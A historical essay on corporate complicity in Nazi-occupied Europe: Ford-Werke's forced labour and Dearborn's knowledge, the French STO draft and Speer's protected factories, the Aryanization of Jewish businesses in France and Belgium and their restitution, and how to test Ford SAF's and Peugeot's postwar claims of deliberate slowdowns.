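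In August 1944 the German government allowed carmakers to apply for concentration camp prisoners, and 50 men from Buchenwald soon arrived at Ford-Werke. The company paid the government for their work, and the prisoners received nothing. Reich writes that the plant used at most 65 such prisoners over time, but the study he was commenting on gives 65 as the minimum.

Reich also writes that communication between Dearborn and Cologne had stopped by November 1941, before Ford-Werke used forced or slave labour. His definitions of forced labourers (conscripted civilians) and slave labourers (camp prisoners) leave out prisoners of war. Between 100 and 200 prisoners of war, possibly French, had reached the plant in September 1940, when Dearborn and Cologne were still in contact. Ford-Werke was short of workers and had an urgent order for barge motors, which according to Schmidt were meant for the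 invasion of England. The break in communication therefore cannot by itself explain why Dearborn would not have known about these prisoners, though the timing does not prove that anyone told Dearborn about them.

The blog post *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (2021) discusses independent research on Opel by the historian Reinhold Billstein and his co-authors. They found that Opel's own security force guarded its prisoners of war and civilian forced labourers, while the SS guarded the concentration camp prisoners. Opel therefore did more than accept forced labourers whom the state supplied and controlled. Their book also covers Ford-Werke, and the post describes Ford's study as reaching quite different findings.

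### Whether the parents knowingly armed Germany

The case against Ford is strongest for the years before the war, and the case that it had lost control is strongest after 1941. The main evidence in the Ford Motor Company study is as follows:

- **1936:** Ford and Ford-Werke agreed with the German government to trade exports for licences to buy crude rubber from Ford subsidiaries. The government took 30 percent of the tyres made from the rubber.
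- **Between 1936 and 1939:** With Ford's approval, Ford-Werke and a supplier made troop carriers for the German army in Berlin.
- **Late 1938:** Ford-Werke imported partly assembled trucks from Ford to meet German government demands. The army used them in the invasion and occupation of Czechoslovakia.
- **Late 1939:** At the German authorities' request, Schmidt and Albert helped set up a separate company to make military equipment, without Ford's prior approval.
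- **June 1940:** Henry Ford, the company's founder, withdrew from a plan to build aircraft engines, most of them for Britain. In July Albert reported that this had "greatly helped" Ford-Werke avoid making war material.
- **September 1940:** The American engineer Valentine Tallberg left Germany after almost four months' work there.
- **June 1941:** Germany froze American assets after the United States had frozen German ones.

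The troop carriers are the clearest evidence that Ford knowingly supplied the German military. The trucks of 1938 are harder to judge, because the German government may not have told Ford where it meant to send them. After the war, Albert told American investigators that he had not known how the army would use the trucks and felt "doublecrossed". But when he and Schmidt were seeking the custodianship, they had told the German authorities that these imports helped the army through a shortage, and Albert had a motive for what he said on each occasion.

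Henry Ford refused to build engines for Britain. He said his American factories would make war material only for the US government, but he let his British and Canadian subsidiaries arm their own countries, so his refusal does not show that he favoured Germany. His policy also did not require Ford-Werke to stop making trucks for the German army.

Ford-Werke built between 87,000 and 92,000 vehicles during the war and made about a third of Germany's military trucks. Judging by its yearly figures, it had built almost half of the vehicles by the end of 1941. The total includes passenger cars, which it stopped making in February 1941. Reich calls Ford-Werke a marginal producer in both volume and strategic importance, which is difficult to reconcile with its share of military truck production.

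Reich argues that, unless Ford gave up its investment, the German managers had little choice but to try to meet Nazi demands. That may describe the managers' position fairly, but it also means that Dearborn could have given up the investment, though doing so would have been expensive. Dearborn kept it, knowing that the plant made trucks for the German military. There is much less evidence that Dearborn directed Ford-Werke after 1941. Ford continued to receive some news from France, including a letter dated 11 March 1942 about the bombing of Poissy, but receiving news about a plant does not show that Dearborn could give it orders.

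These findings do not automatically apply to General Motors. Opel built about 92,000 three-ton trucks between 1940 and 1944, and Reich found in earlier research that the Nazi government consistently treated Ford-Werke worse than Opel. Determining what General Motors knew would require examining its correspondence with Opel.

### Profits and postwar claims

Ford concluded in a study published in December 2001 that it had not profited from Ford-Werke's wartime operations, according to JTA's *Ford Had No Control over Slave Labor at Its German Subsidiary* (2001). Ford-Werke's net income grew from 1938 until 1943, but the subsidiary made large losses in 1944 and 1945, which, according to Reich, wiped out the earlier profits.

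Ford-Werke declared dividends for 1938 to 1943, but the German government would not let them leave the country. The postwar currency conversion cut their value by 90 percent. In 1951 Ford used what remained, about $60,000, to help buy IG Farben's shares in Ford-Werke. The dividends brought Ford little money, but the accounts do not show how much the underpaid foreign workers helped keep the plant in production.

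In 1943 Ford wrote off its whole investment in Ford-Werke, about $8 million, as American law allowed. In 1954 it put the investment back on its books at $557,000. In 1965 it claimed $7.05 million from the US government for war losses at Ford-Werke and its Austrian subsidiaries, and a settlement commission awarded it $785,321.

The Cologne plant was damaged but usable, and on 8 May 1945, the day the war in Europe ended, it produced a truck for the US Army. Schmidt lost his job but was cleared in denazification proceedings in 1947. In 1950 he returned to Ford-Werke as a technical adviser with the support of Ford executives, and he served on its management board until 1958. Ford's management in Dearborn had evidently decided that his conduct as custodian did not rule out employing him again.

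## Protected factories and the deportation of labour

The foreign workers at Ford's Cologne plant were part of a workforce of millions. In *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz*, Spoerer (2001) counts 5.7 million foreign civilians, 1.9 million prisoners of war and about 400,000 concentration camp prisoners working in Germany in July 1944. Together they made up almost 26 percent of all employees there.

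Some of the civilians deported to work in Germany came from factories in France, Belgium and the Netherlands that were already filling German orders. Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler put in charge of labour allocation in 1942, wanted to bring these workers to Germany, but Albert Speer, the armaments minister, came to prefer that they work for Germany in their home factories. The dispute led in September 1943 to the creation of protected factories, whose workers Sauckel could not take. Louis Renault and many Dutch owners later defended their German contracts by arguing that the work had kept their employees out of Germany.

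### From volunteers to the STO

At first Germany recruited French workers by offering them jobs. The Académie de Nantes' *Travailleurs contraints pendant la seconde guerre mondiale* puts the number of volunteers before the summer of 1942 at about 70,000. Many came from poor backgrounds, according to the historian Raphaël Spina.

In June 1942 Pierre Laval, the head of the Vichy government, began the Relève ("relief"), under which Germany was to release one French prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who went to work there. It failed as a voluntary scheme. In *L'inspection du travail et la main-d'œuvre sous l'Occupation*, a history of the French labour inspectorate, De Taillac (2020) reports that only 17,000 skilled workers signed up in the first three months, against a target of 150,000.

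On 22 August Sauckel ordered forced recruitment throughout occupied Europe. Laval wanted a French law in place of the German order, so French and German officials drafted one together in Paris. His cabinet adopted it on 4 September over the objections of several ministers. It let the government assign men aged 18 to 50 and women aged 21 to 35 to any work it judged useful to the nation. Ville de Paris' *The War Goes On* points out that the law did not mention that the work might be abroad. The Relève continued in name, but a labour inspector could now sign the contract for a worker who refused.

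Sauckel demanded another 250,000 workers in January 1943. In February Vichy created the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), which conscripted young men by year of birth. Until then the draft had fallen mainly on factory staff.

| Period | Workers demanded | Workers sent |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1942, voluntary Relève | 150,000 skilled | 17,000 skilled |
| June to December 1942, first Sauckel drive | about 250,000 | 239,750 |
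| January to March 1943, second drive | 250,000 | about 250,000 |
| January to June 1944, after the protected factories | 500,000 | 33,000 |

The 1942 and 1943 rows are based on de Taillac and Ville de Paris, and the figure for the first drive includes the summer's volunteers. The target for that drive is calculated from de Taillac's statement that France met 95 percent of it. The figures for 1944 are Speer's. A third drive began in April 1943.

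According to Spina's thesis, *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*, Vichy's laws forced 600,000 to 650,000 people to leave. France was the only occupied country to supply all the workers Germany asked for, at least until the summer of 1943. Spina finds that people at first cared more about making the draft fall equally on everyone than about escaping it, and mass disobedience came later.

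Most of the conscripts lived in barracks and worked for ordinary German firms. For this reason, French courts later refused them the legal status of deportees, although historians often speak of the deportation of labour. Spina estimates, however, that up to 6,000 French workers, including volunteers and former prisoners of war, were sent to concentration camps, and that 30,000 to 50,000 spent at least three weeks in "re-education" labour camps.

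### How employers helped to choose the workers

In the autumn of 1942 Franco-German commissions and French officials told each industrial firm how many workers it had to give up. The employer set the selection criteria of skill, age and family responsibilities. From mid-October officials added 25 percent to the quotas to allow for people who were unfit or failed to appear. Time's *France Factories at Work*, a wartime report, describes lists drawn up in the factories in advance of men between 18 and 50 with fewer than three living children.

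Gnome et Rhône, an aircraft engine maker in Paris, had sought German orders soon after the defeat. In October 1942 its management put up about fifty notices in the workshops listing 445 workers who were to leave that Sunday. A labour inspector had chosen them in agreement with a German representative. After the first departures, 410 workers were still due to go. Doctors rejected 111 of them, 204 signed contracts and 95 refused. The management summoned these 95 by telegram, while German police came to the plant to check who was there.

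In December the 51 workers selected at the company's Gennevilliers plant fled. German police and soldiers seized 46 others, whatever their age or family situation, and sent them to Germany the same evening. They held another 17 as hostages until everyone on the list reported for departure.

The two episodes help explain why an employer might cooperate in naming workers, since the Germans could take people at random if he did not. They also qualify the City of Paris's statement that strategic industries were not subject to labour requisitions. Doing important work for Germany did not reliably protect anyone at this stage, and in February and March 1943 the Germans rounded up workers at Peugeot's main plant too.

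Some employers had more influence over which workers left than Vichy liked. In January 1943 it instructed its officials to prevent company heads from drawing up the departure lists and to leave the task to labour inspectors. An owner who wrote his own list could spare fathers of young children, but he could also keep the workers he needed and send the rest. Elsewhere, when the Organisation Todt needed builders, the Germans sometimes ordered employers to name a fixed number of workers on their own responsibility.

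### The bargain between Speer and Bichelonne

Speer explained his objection to Sauckel's labour drives in his Nuremberg testimony, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project. He said that while 400,000 workers went from France to Germany, French production lost 800,000 workers, and the number of people in France working for Germany fell by 450,000. By these figures, Speer lost more than one worker for each one Sauckel gained. People were fleeing to the woods to escape the draft, which emptied the factories and strengthened the Resistance.

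Speer also wanted to move the production of shoes, clothing, furniture and other consumer goods to western Europe, where plants stood idle. He could then use the German plants, with their staff, buildings and electricity, for armaments. He hoped this would free a million German workers.

The plan needed French labour, so Speer asked Jean Bichelonne, the Vichy production minister, whether he could supply it. Bichelonne answered that he could get people into French plants if they were not running away for fear of deportation. One of Speer's officials recalled the exchange at a German meeting in 1944, and the minutes appear in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume II*. Laval had forbidden Bichelonne to discuss labour with Speer, so in September 1943 the two men instead agreed to classify French production as "blocked", which exempted its workers from deportation by Sauckel.

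The Germans called a protected factory a Sperrbetrieb, or S-Betrieb. Sauckel told the Central Planning Board, which allocated resources in the German war economy, that his French offices had reported, "Everything is at an end here, it is useless to go on."

Hitler supported the protected factories but also wanted more French labour in Germany, and asked for a "happy union" of the two, according to Mazal Library's extract from a conference of January 1944. The plan for 1944 therefore included 500,000 workers from France. Speer testified that 33,000 came in the first half of the year.

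### What the status did for a factory

A hypothetical engineering works has 400 employees and yearly sales of 10 million francs, including 6.5 million from German orders. The owner needs German approval for the factory to become protected, because Speer set up the scheme with the military commander in France. At least 70 percent of its work must be for the Reich, the threshold mentioned earlier for the chemical firm Ugine. The owner can reach 70 percent by replacing a French order worth 500,000 francs with a German one of the same value.

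All 400 employees are then exempt from being drafted to work in Germany, including those still working on French orders. A man from another firm who is called up can take a job at the works instead, and the labour offices cannot remove him. If the owner later turns down German work and the factory falls below the threshold, the whole staff may presumably lose their exemption.

Speer described the agreement more broadly, as covering all French production. He may have been simplifying, since a 70 percent rule would have left out many firms.

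He gave the tribunal no total for the plants or workers covered. In January 1944 he spoke of placing about a million additional workers in French industry, but that was a goal. Figures from the City of Paris indicate how many people such a scheme could affect. During the occupation, 171,000 Parisians left to work in Germany, while 71,000 worked directly for the occupier in Paris and 350,000 indirectly. Not all of those 350,000 can have worked in protected factories.

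The agreement changed what a manager risked by refusing a German order. In 1941 he risked losing his allocation of coal or steel. By the end of 1943 a refusal could also expose his employees to the draft, even if he was willing to bear the financial loss. Accepting the order helped him recruit, because people who wanted to avoid being sent to work in Germany had a reason to apply to him. It presumably also gave him more power over his workers, since they lost their exemption if they lost their jobs.

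Working in a protected factory was a legal way to avoid being sent to Germany. Spina coined the word *refusance* for such methods, which also included using false medical certificates and joining the police. These methods let people escape the draft without going into hiding, but those in protected factories were still working for the German war economy.

The occupier gained from that choice. Speer's official agreed with Sauckel that the plants drew in workers like a suction pump, and said they were meant to. Hitler also expected the labour draft to drive French people into them. Without the threat of being sent to Germany, workers would have had less reason to enter an S-Betrieb.

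### Whether German orders protected workers

The fall in departures is the best evidence for the employers' defence. Speer testified that they dropped from between 80,000 and 100,000 a month to 3,000 or 4,000, though his total of 33,000 for the first half of 1944 averages slightly more, at 5,500 a month. His figure of 80,000 to 100,000 matches the second drive, when about 83,000 people left each month, so it may be too high for the period just before the agreement.

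The protected factories were only one reason why fewer workers went to Germany. Speer himself mentioned the growth of the Resistance and said that workers had been refusing more often since the spring of 1943. Sauckel told the 1944 meeting that Laval had declared in late summer that he would send no more people to Germany.

Speer's testimony also served his own defence, because the prosecution held him jointly responsible for the deportations. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Translation of Document 556-13-PS* (1946) records that on 4 January 1943 he telephoned from Hitler's headquarters to pass on a decision that recruitment in France could proceed with "sharpened measures". That April he vetoed a proposal to use German labour to make up a shortage in the coal mines, according to a Nuremberg text on the history website PHDN. He therefore did not consistently oppose forced recruitment. But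 Sauckel's complaints and the notes of the January 1944 conference, which date from the war, confirm that the two men were in conflict over French labour.

The timing weakens the defence more than these doubts about Speer do. The first two drives took about 490,000 people, including the early volunteers, roughly three-quarters of Spina's total for forced departures. De Taillac cites a lower estimate by Spina of 55 to 60 percent. By either estimate, most forced workers had left by the end of March 1943, six months before the agreement. The threat of deportation also became serious only in 1942, so it cannot explain why a firm looked for German contracts in 1940.

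The argument that German orders protected workers from deportation is much stronger for the last year of the occupation. A manager who kept a German order in early 1944 could reasonably believe that it was keeping his workers out of Germany. Speer's policy also included closing French plants to release labour for priority work, so a firm without German orders could lose both its workers and its business.

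It is harder to establish whether an owner who protected his workers acted for their sake, because concern for them and concern for the business led to the same decision. Sauckel wanted skilled workers such as toolmakers for Germany, but they were expensive to replace, and a firm that still had them in 1945 would recover faster.

The two motives would have led to different decisions about easily replaceable workers. An owner concerned mainly with his employees' safety would have tried to keep unskilled staff too, and perhaps hired people who had received a call-up even if he had little work for them. At the 1944 meeting, Timm expected German offices to complain of an unjustified surplus of skilled workers in French plants. Such a surplus would suggest that firms were keeping labour they did not currently need, but either motive could explain it. Records of which unskilled workers a firm kept,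 hired and gave up would be better evidence.

The exemption was also meant to help the German war effort by releasing Germans for armaments work. A worker who took a protected job to avoid deportation was still under compulsion. At Nuremberg, the presiding judge interrupted Speer's lawyer to point out that the prosecution considered forcing people to work in France just as illegal as taking them to Germany.

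### Belgium and the Netherlands

Speer testified that he extended the scheme to Belgium and the Netherlands, and that there too only about a tenth of the planned number of workers went to Germany. He gave no separate totals for the two countries.

Belgium had no government of its own to pass a labour law in 1942, so the German order on compulsory work applied directly. De Taillac notes that Belgian officials and judges were very reluctant to pursue people who had disobeyed a German order. The Galopin doctrine had counted on exchanging production for exemptions. The protected factories finally made this exchange possible, but by then Germany had taken many Belgian workers.

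In the Netherlands, the case of the Jaffa engineering works shows that protected status did not depend on the owner's willingness to collaborate. Jaffa had come under German administration and was late delivering its engines, but its workers were exempted in January 1944, presumably because the German navy needed the engines.

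## Who profited from the seizure of Jewish-owned businesses

The authorities took businesses and other property from Jews, then sold them to non-Jews or closed them down, a process they called Aryanization. A businessman who bought a shop taken from a Jewish competitor gained directly from the owner's loss, so he could not argue that he had acted to protect his workers, as a manager who kept a German order in 1944 could.

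In 1997 the French prime minister asked an inquiry under Jean Mattéoli to find out how much Jews had lost and who had profited. The Mission Mattéoli's volume on businesses and buildings, *Aryanisation économique et restitutions* (Prost, Skoutelsky and Étienne, 2000), estimates that officials opened about 50,000 files, for a Jewish population of about 330,000. Some 31,000 concerned the Seine department (Paris and its inner suburbs), 11,000 the rest of the occupied zone, and 7,000 to 8,000 the south. The total includes buildings, although the Los Angeles Times (2000) described all 50,000 as companies.

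### How France took a business from its owner

The Germans started the seizure of Jewish-owned businesses in the occupied zone. In September 1940 they ordered Jewish businesses to register and display a yellow poster. In October they defined a Jewish business as one with a Jewish manager or a board more than one-third Jewish. In November the military commander told administrators to end Jewish influence in the French economy. They could encourage the owner to sell, or they could sell or liquidate the business themselves.

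Vichy had passed antisemitic laws without German prompting, but it followed the German lead in seizing Jewish-owned businesses. It objected mainly to losing control, and it feared that Germans would acquire whole sections of the economy and that open plunder would discredit its policy. In December 1940 the ministry of industrial production therefore created an office to supervise the provisional administrators, the Service de contrôle des administrateurs provisoires (SCAP). A new Commissariat-General for Jewish Affairs took over SCAP in 1941.

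Owners could at first receive the proceeds of a sale, until a German ordinance of April 1941 blocked them. Vichy's law of 22 July 1941 then extended Aryanization to both zones and to almost all property except family homes. The justice minister, Joseph Barthélemy, objected that the law gave some French citizens weaker property rights than resident foreigners, but he signed it. The procedure now had four main steps:

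1. Officials appointed a provisional administrator, who put up a red poster, made an inventory and took charge of the business.
2. An expert valued it. If nobody paid his price, the commissariat usually cut it by 20 percent, then accepted an auction or a much cheaper private sale.
3. The commissariat checked that the price was "normal" and that the buyer was neither Jewish nor acting for the owner. The German military command also reviewed cases worth more than 200,000 francs.
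4. After payment of debts, 10 percent of the proceeds went to the commissariat. The rest went into a blocked account in the owner's name at the Caisse des dépôts et consignations, a state financial institution.

These checks took so long that 58 percent of the files in the northern zone were still unfinished in June 1944. For buildings the figure was about four in five. Among completed cases, the split between sales and liquidations varied by trade. Liquidation was especially common in clothing and shoes, which had many small workshops. Officials also struck up to a third of tailors and milliners off the trade registers and let them work only for non-Jewish suppliers. Many hoped this status would protect them, but they were among the first the police seized in the round-up of July 1942.

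### One sale in figures

Prost and colleagues describe the sale of an electrical wholesale business in 1941. A young man offered 150,000 francs, but the administrator suspected him of acting for the owner and chose another buyer, who offered 50,000. The German authorities agreed. After a Paris bidder complained, the commissariat ordered a sale by sealed bids. The Parisian had offered 80,000 francs, and the administrator's candidate now bid 81,150 and won, which Prost and colleagues call an obvious fraud.

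The last three rows below apply the July 1941 law's rules to the price, assuming the business had no debts or other costs.

| Item | Francs |
|---|---|
| Highest offer | 150,000 |
| Price paid | 81,150 |
| Commissariat's 10 percent | 8,115 |
| Balance for the blocked account | 73,035 |
| Amount the owner could freely draw | 0 |

In one sale, the buyer paid 46 percent less than the highest offer, though that offer was not an expert valuation. In what appears to be the same case, a notary tried in March 1943 to deposit a balance of more than 100,000 francs. The business presumably had other assets, which would explain the balance. The administrator never submitted his final accounts, and the notary still held the money at the Liberation. Officials had sometimes let owners have money for living expenses, but stopped authorizing this at the end of 1941.

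The sale of a small workshop might leave nothing to deposit. A Polish-born tailor in the rue de Turenne in Paris had declared a profit of 26,469 francs in 1940. His administrator auctioned the equipment, including three sewing machines, for 12,300 francs, which was less than the tailor's tax debt of about 14,000 francs. The tailor said that two of the machines belonged to other people and asked to keep his own, because he had a seriously ill child and could work only at home. The Germans later deported him, and he died at Majdanek.

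### What each group gained

Buyers with friends in the commissariat got the best bargains. Émile Terroine, a scientist who ran the restitution service in Lyon after the Liberation, reported that a friend of the commissariat's deputy director had paid 41,000 francs for a business worth a million. In another case, a jeweller's shop was sold for the value of its stock alone, so the buyer got the lease, the customers and the name for nothing. But officials also rejected many low prices. One administrator, the president of a trade association, arranged his own replacement so he could buy a fabric shop for 10,000 francs. The commissariat refused the sale because someone else had offered 50,000.

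Competitors could profit without buying anything. Vichy's organization committees proposed administrators and often pressed for liquidation, which removed rivals at a time when goods were scarce. In October 1942 the committee for commerce wrote that liquidation should be the rule and sale the exception. Committees also hoped to break up retail chains such as André shoes and Lévitan furniture. Sale prices don't reflect this kind of gain, so the sums in the official accounts understate what French business got from Aryanization.

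The authorities appointed about 7,800 administrators, one of whom apparently handled more than 300 businesses. An administrator earned only 300 or 500 francs for closing a workshop with no assets, but larger businesses paid more and offered chances to steal. In the Hérault, one man took 45,000 francs in profits from a small butcher's shop over thirteen months and then fled. Other administrators ran businesses for their owners and gave them back. One, the chief clerk of a clothing firm, kept the firm unsold throughout the war and returned to his old job when his employer came home.

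Notaries drew up the deeds, presumably for their usual fees, and in June 1944 they were holding 1.3 billion francs from sales. Many disliked this work and slowed it down because they feared courts would later annul the sales. Banks froze about 64,000 accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times. JTA reports that Vichy ordered banks to sell Jewish customers' shares "without delay, nor market considerations". The banks may have earned commission on these sales.

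The French state's property office, the Domaines, sold shares worth 1.6 billion francs by June 1944. It kept 2 percent, part of which paid for staff bonuses. About 856 million francs of the proceeds went towards a billion-franc fine that the Germans had imposed on Jews. The Germans also charged for supervising the administrators, and they sometimes gave preference to buyers whose firms were useful to them. Jewish-owned firms that worked for Germany occasionally escaped Aryanization for the same reason.

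The commissariat's accounts for June 1944 imply total proceeds of about 3.5 billion francs. Prost and colleagues consider this too low because it omits money held by notaries in the south. But at the 1943 rate, France paid Germany about 3.5 billion francs in occupation costs every week. The money therefore mattered far less to the two governments than to the owners, whom the policy deprived of their livelihoods, and to the buyers and competitors.

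### Whether buyers needed the businesses, or saved them from the Germans

Buying a seized Jewish-owned business was usually more voluntary than supplying the Germans, by the same test of choice used for German orders. A factory that refused those orders risked losing its coal, steel or workers, while a businessman who did not bid for a Jewish-owned shop lost only a possible bargain. Auctions drew few bidders, and one administrator explained a low price by saying that buyers did not get the same security as in an ordinary sale.

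Not all buyers were established competitors, because anyone who wanted to start a business needed a permit and could be refused one. A furrier from Rouen had lost her husband at the front in May 1940 and her house to war damage. When she asked to open a workshop in Paris, officials refused because Jewish-owned businesses were available, so she bought one. She had more reason to claim need than an established competitor did, but the Jewish owner still lost his business.

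The claim that French buyers kept firms out of German hands has some basis, since Vichy also feared German takeovers and set up SCAP partly to prevent them. The claim is most plausible for large companies that German firms might have wanted. It does not apply to small property such as a tailor's sewing machines, and it cannot justify liquidation, which left no firm to save. It also does not explain why a buyer should have kept a business after the Germans left.

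Some people bought businesses to protect the owners. Friends took over businesses in the autumn of 1940, and the commissariat spent years looking for secret promises to return them. At a shoe shop in Nice, a manager who was probably working with the owner fought the administrator in court and regained the shop in March 1944. Other buyers formed an association in 1943 with the commissariat's support, and in September 1944 it called on its members to defend their "acquired rights". Whether a buyer was ready to return the business is better evidence of his motives than a postwar claim that he was protecting it, though some buyers returned businesses only because they knew a court would make them.

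### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium's official inquiry, the Study Commission Jewish assets (known as the Buysse commission), reported in 2001. According to its *Final evaluation, conclusions and proposals*, the German military administration wanted to exploit the economy with few troops, so it tried to work through Belgian law and officials, which limited what it could seize. The secretaries-general refused to issue the first anti-Jewish measures, citing the constitution, so the Germans issued them as their own edicts in October 1940. They also set up a trust company under Belgian law, the Brüsseler Treuhandgesellschaft, which could manage Jewish property but not own it.

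In Belgium, the Germans liquidated some Jewish businesses below their value. They placed others under German managers, who charged excessive fees and passed part of them to the Reich treasury. Much of the cash ended up in frozen accounts at the Société française de Banque et de Dépôts. Belgian courts obstructed forced sales of buildings, and according to the book chapter *Belgium*, the Germans sold less than 10 percent of Jewish-owned real estate. They rented out most of the rest and paid the rents into blocked accounts.

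The Germans also put administrators over Jewish-owned firms in the Netherlands. Seyss-Inquart's civilian administration there presumably had less need than the military administration in Brussels to make seizures comply with national law.

### What owners got back

French restitution began with the easier cases. An ordinance of November 1944 returned businesses that administrators had not yet sold. In the Lyon region, Terroine's service had already restored 343 of the 345 unsold businesses it dealt with, but it had completed a settlement for only one of 96 sold businesses. The owners of another 199 had been deported.

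An ordinance of April 1945 declared forced sales void and treated the buyers as possessors in bad faith, much like receivers of stolen goods. In the case of the furrier from Rouen, the judge annulled her purchase without considering whether she had acted honestly. Buyers entitled to a refund of the price lost 10 percent of it to the treasury. By the end of 1950 the civil court for the Seine had issued 10,207 judgments under the ordinance, including some appeals.

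An owner who won his case could still wait months while experts worked out what had happened to his stock and profits. The state repaid the commissariat's levy and the administrator's fees only after a law of June 1948. A workshop that had lost its machines and customers was hard to restore.

Insurance Journal (2000) reports that the French inquiry found owners or heirs had recovered 90 to 95 percent of the property after the war. That figure includes apartments, bank accounts and art, so it doesn't measure the recovery of businesses alone. The remainder included property that nobody had claimed, often because the Germans had killed the owner and the heirs. The World Jewish Congress had dismissed the inquiry's statistics as "juvenile", according to J. Weekly. The inquiry recommended that the government and banks give about $350 million to a Holocaust memorial foundation as compensation for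 unreturned assets.

Belgium did worse at restitution, except in diamonds, where the Buysse commission found it almost complete. The country had no special procedure for Jewish victims and at first treated refugees from Germany and Austria as owners of enemy property. A war damage law of 1947 restricted compensation by nationality, so only about 7 percent of the prewar Jewish population could claim. Belgium created a commission to compensate for the remaining losses only under an act of December 2001. Claimants had one year to apply, according to *Jewish Community Indemnification Commission*.

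## Claims of a double game and of deliberate slowdowns

Some buyers of Jewish-owned businesses said they had bought them only to keep them safe for the owners. Managers who had supplied the Germans likewise said they had accepted the orders because they had to, then delivered late or badly, hidden workers and materials, or helped the resistance. Such claims are hard to check, because a manager who slowed production on purpose wanted the Germans to blame ordinary shortages.

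### What a firm could do unseen

Builders on German sites had some hidden control over their accounts and the speed and quality of their work, and they could divert materials or shelter men who had evaded the STO. Lemmes adds that they could also pass information to the resistance.

Supervision was thin in factories too. When Volkswagen took over supervision of Peugeot's main works in 1943, it sent about a dozen people to a plant with some 8,000 workers. They had to rely on Peugeot's engineers to explain why a tool was late or a drawing was missing.

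Most of these tricks could also make money for the owner. A builder who put too little cement in a bunker weakened it, but he could also use the leftover cement on a French site or sell it on the black market. Evidence that a firm cheated the Germans therefore does not prove that it was trying to harm them.

### How to test the claim

Four comparisons can help to separate a deliberate slowdown from bad conditions or an excuse invented later:

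1. Compare output with what the plant could have made from the machines, materials and workers it actually had. A fall in output means little if coal and labour fell as fast.
2. Compare the plant with similar ones. A firm that fell well behind its competitors has a better case, but this test fails if the whole industry was slowing down together.
3. Compare records from the occupation with postwar testimony. Managers seldom wrote down that they were obstructing the Germans, and after the Liberation they had reason to exaggerate it. German complaints from the time are better evidence, although a German official could also blame the French for his own failures.
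4. Date the change. A slowdown that began in 1941, when Germany seemed to be winning, is harder to explain as insurance against an Allied victory than one that began in 1943.

### Ford SAF

After the war, Ford SAF, Ford's French subsidiary, claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have. Horn and Imlay examine this claim in their book, using French records, Ford's papers and the files of German armaments offices in France.

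The company's output fell far short of the 2,000 trucks a month planned in Cologne, which seems to support the claim of a deliberate slowdown. But that figure was a German target, not a measure of what the plant could produce with the steel and workers available, especially after the bombing of 1942. The US Treasury also found during the war that output had risen above its peacetime level, which is difficult to reconcile with a slowdown in the early years.

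Comparison with other carmakers doesn't support Ford SAF's case either. French makers together built about 1,000 vehicles a month between January and August 1944. British intelligence estimated that Ford SAF was building 400 to 500 of these, which would be two-fifths to half of the national total, although it had not been among the three largest makers before the war. The estimate may be too high, but nothing in these figures suggests that Ford SAF fell further behind than its competitors.

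Maurice Dollfus kept supplying the German army while he struggled to keep the company out of Cologne's control, so that struggle is not evidence of a slowdown. The company may still have held back some production in 1943 or 1944, but the output figures alone do not prove it.

### Peugeot's German orders

The evidence is better for Peugeot's works at Sochaux, in eastern France. Lessmann finds little sign of a slowdown there in the first two years. The first German programme, in December 1940, called for 6,306 vehicles by the end of March, and Peugeot had delivered most of them by mid-March. The company needed the work, since all the vehicles it built from 1940 to 1944 were worth about 1.5 billion francs, not much more than its sales of 1.1 billion in 1939 alone.

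In June 1941 an internal note described an order for half-track tracks as "extremely interesting". The job needed few tools and no specialists, and it would keep 600 to 700 workers busy. A company trying to avoid German work would hardly have written this in a private document.

Peugeot became more difficult for the Germans to deal with in 1942. That May they began negotiating with it over parts for another half-track, designed by the firm Demag, and for months they reported that the talks were still going on. In August General Max Thoenissen, by then head of the German procurement office in Paris, promised Peugeot machine tools and 811 extra workers, most of them prisoners of war. The company did not take on the work until February 1943. That month, participants in a German air armaments meeting complained that the French were playing the various programmes off against each other.

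Peugeot also had practical reasons to hesitate. Its managers told a German officer in late 1942 that customers had promised labour and supplies but delivered very little. The firm had more orders and fewer workers than before, and by September 1942 most of its staff were working 52.5 hours a week, up from less than 40 in early 1941.

In March 1943 Volkswagen took technical control of Peugeot's Sochaux plant. It wanted the foundry and a plant to fall back on if bombers hit its own. The German authorities hoped to supervise more closely a management they had begun to distrust. Under the agreement, Volkswagen became responsible for the production programme, while Peugeot kept control of its commercial and financial affairs. The French managers declared that they were willing in principle to fill any German order. They added that the plant would be most efficient if it made only its own vehicles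 and spare parts.

Volkswagen ordered parts for its military car, the Kübelwagen, and engine cowlings for the Ta 154, a new fighter aircraft built largely of wood. Peugeot's record on these orders was very different from its record on some earlier ones:

| Order | Customer | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks for a three-ton half-track | German army | About 1,100 pairs, 1941 to 1944 |
| Brake units | Klöckner-Humboldt-Deutz | 12,000 by 1943 |
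| Cylinder heads, ordered in late 1941 | Volkswagen | 1,000 of 100,000 |
| Parts for the Demag half-track | Demag | 2% |
| Engine cowlings for the Ta 154 | Volkswagen | 0.5% |
| Engine parts and blocks, ordered in 1943 | Volkswagen | None |

The very low figures in the last four rows come largely from a report that Peugeot prepared in October 1944, when it was in the company's interest to have delivered little to the Germans. But German files also show long delays. In April 1944, nine months after the order for the cowlings, only three-quarters of the tools to make them were ready.

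The table supports two explanations. Peugeot may have obstructed the later orders because it no longer wanted to help Germany. It may also have disliked them because they required new tools and skilled toolmakers for work that might soon stop, whereas the tracks were simple and steady business. Jean-Pierre Peugeot, the company's president, made a similar argument to Volkswagen in March 1943, pointing out that a new model had taken three years to put into production before the war.

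### How Peugeot caused delays

Peugeot's employees and managers later described how they delayed the work. They sent blueprints back and forth between Paris and Sochaux, reported them lost, or altered small details so that the correspondence had to start again. They hid materials and used poor tools so that parts needed reworking. They also shipped casting moulds to Bordeaux and back on invented pretexts.

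Lessmann takes these details partly from statements Peugeot made in 1946 and 1947, while French investigators were examining its conduct. The German records fit them in one respect. At first, officials did not blame the company for the slow start on the Ta 154, because they believed that aircraft work was completely new to it, although Peugeot had been making aircraft engines and parts in 1940. Jean-Pierre Peugeot later testified that the firm had always presented itself as a specialist in small cars to refuse aircraft orders, and that it had kept a bomber fuselage walled up at Sochaux throughout the occupation.

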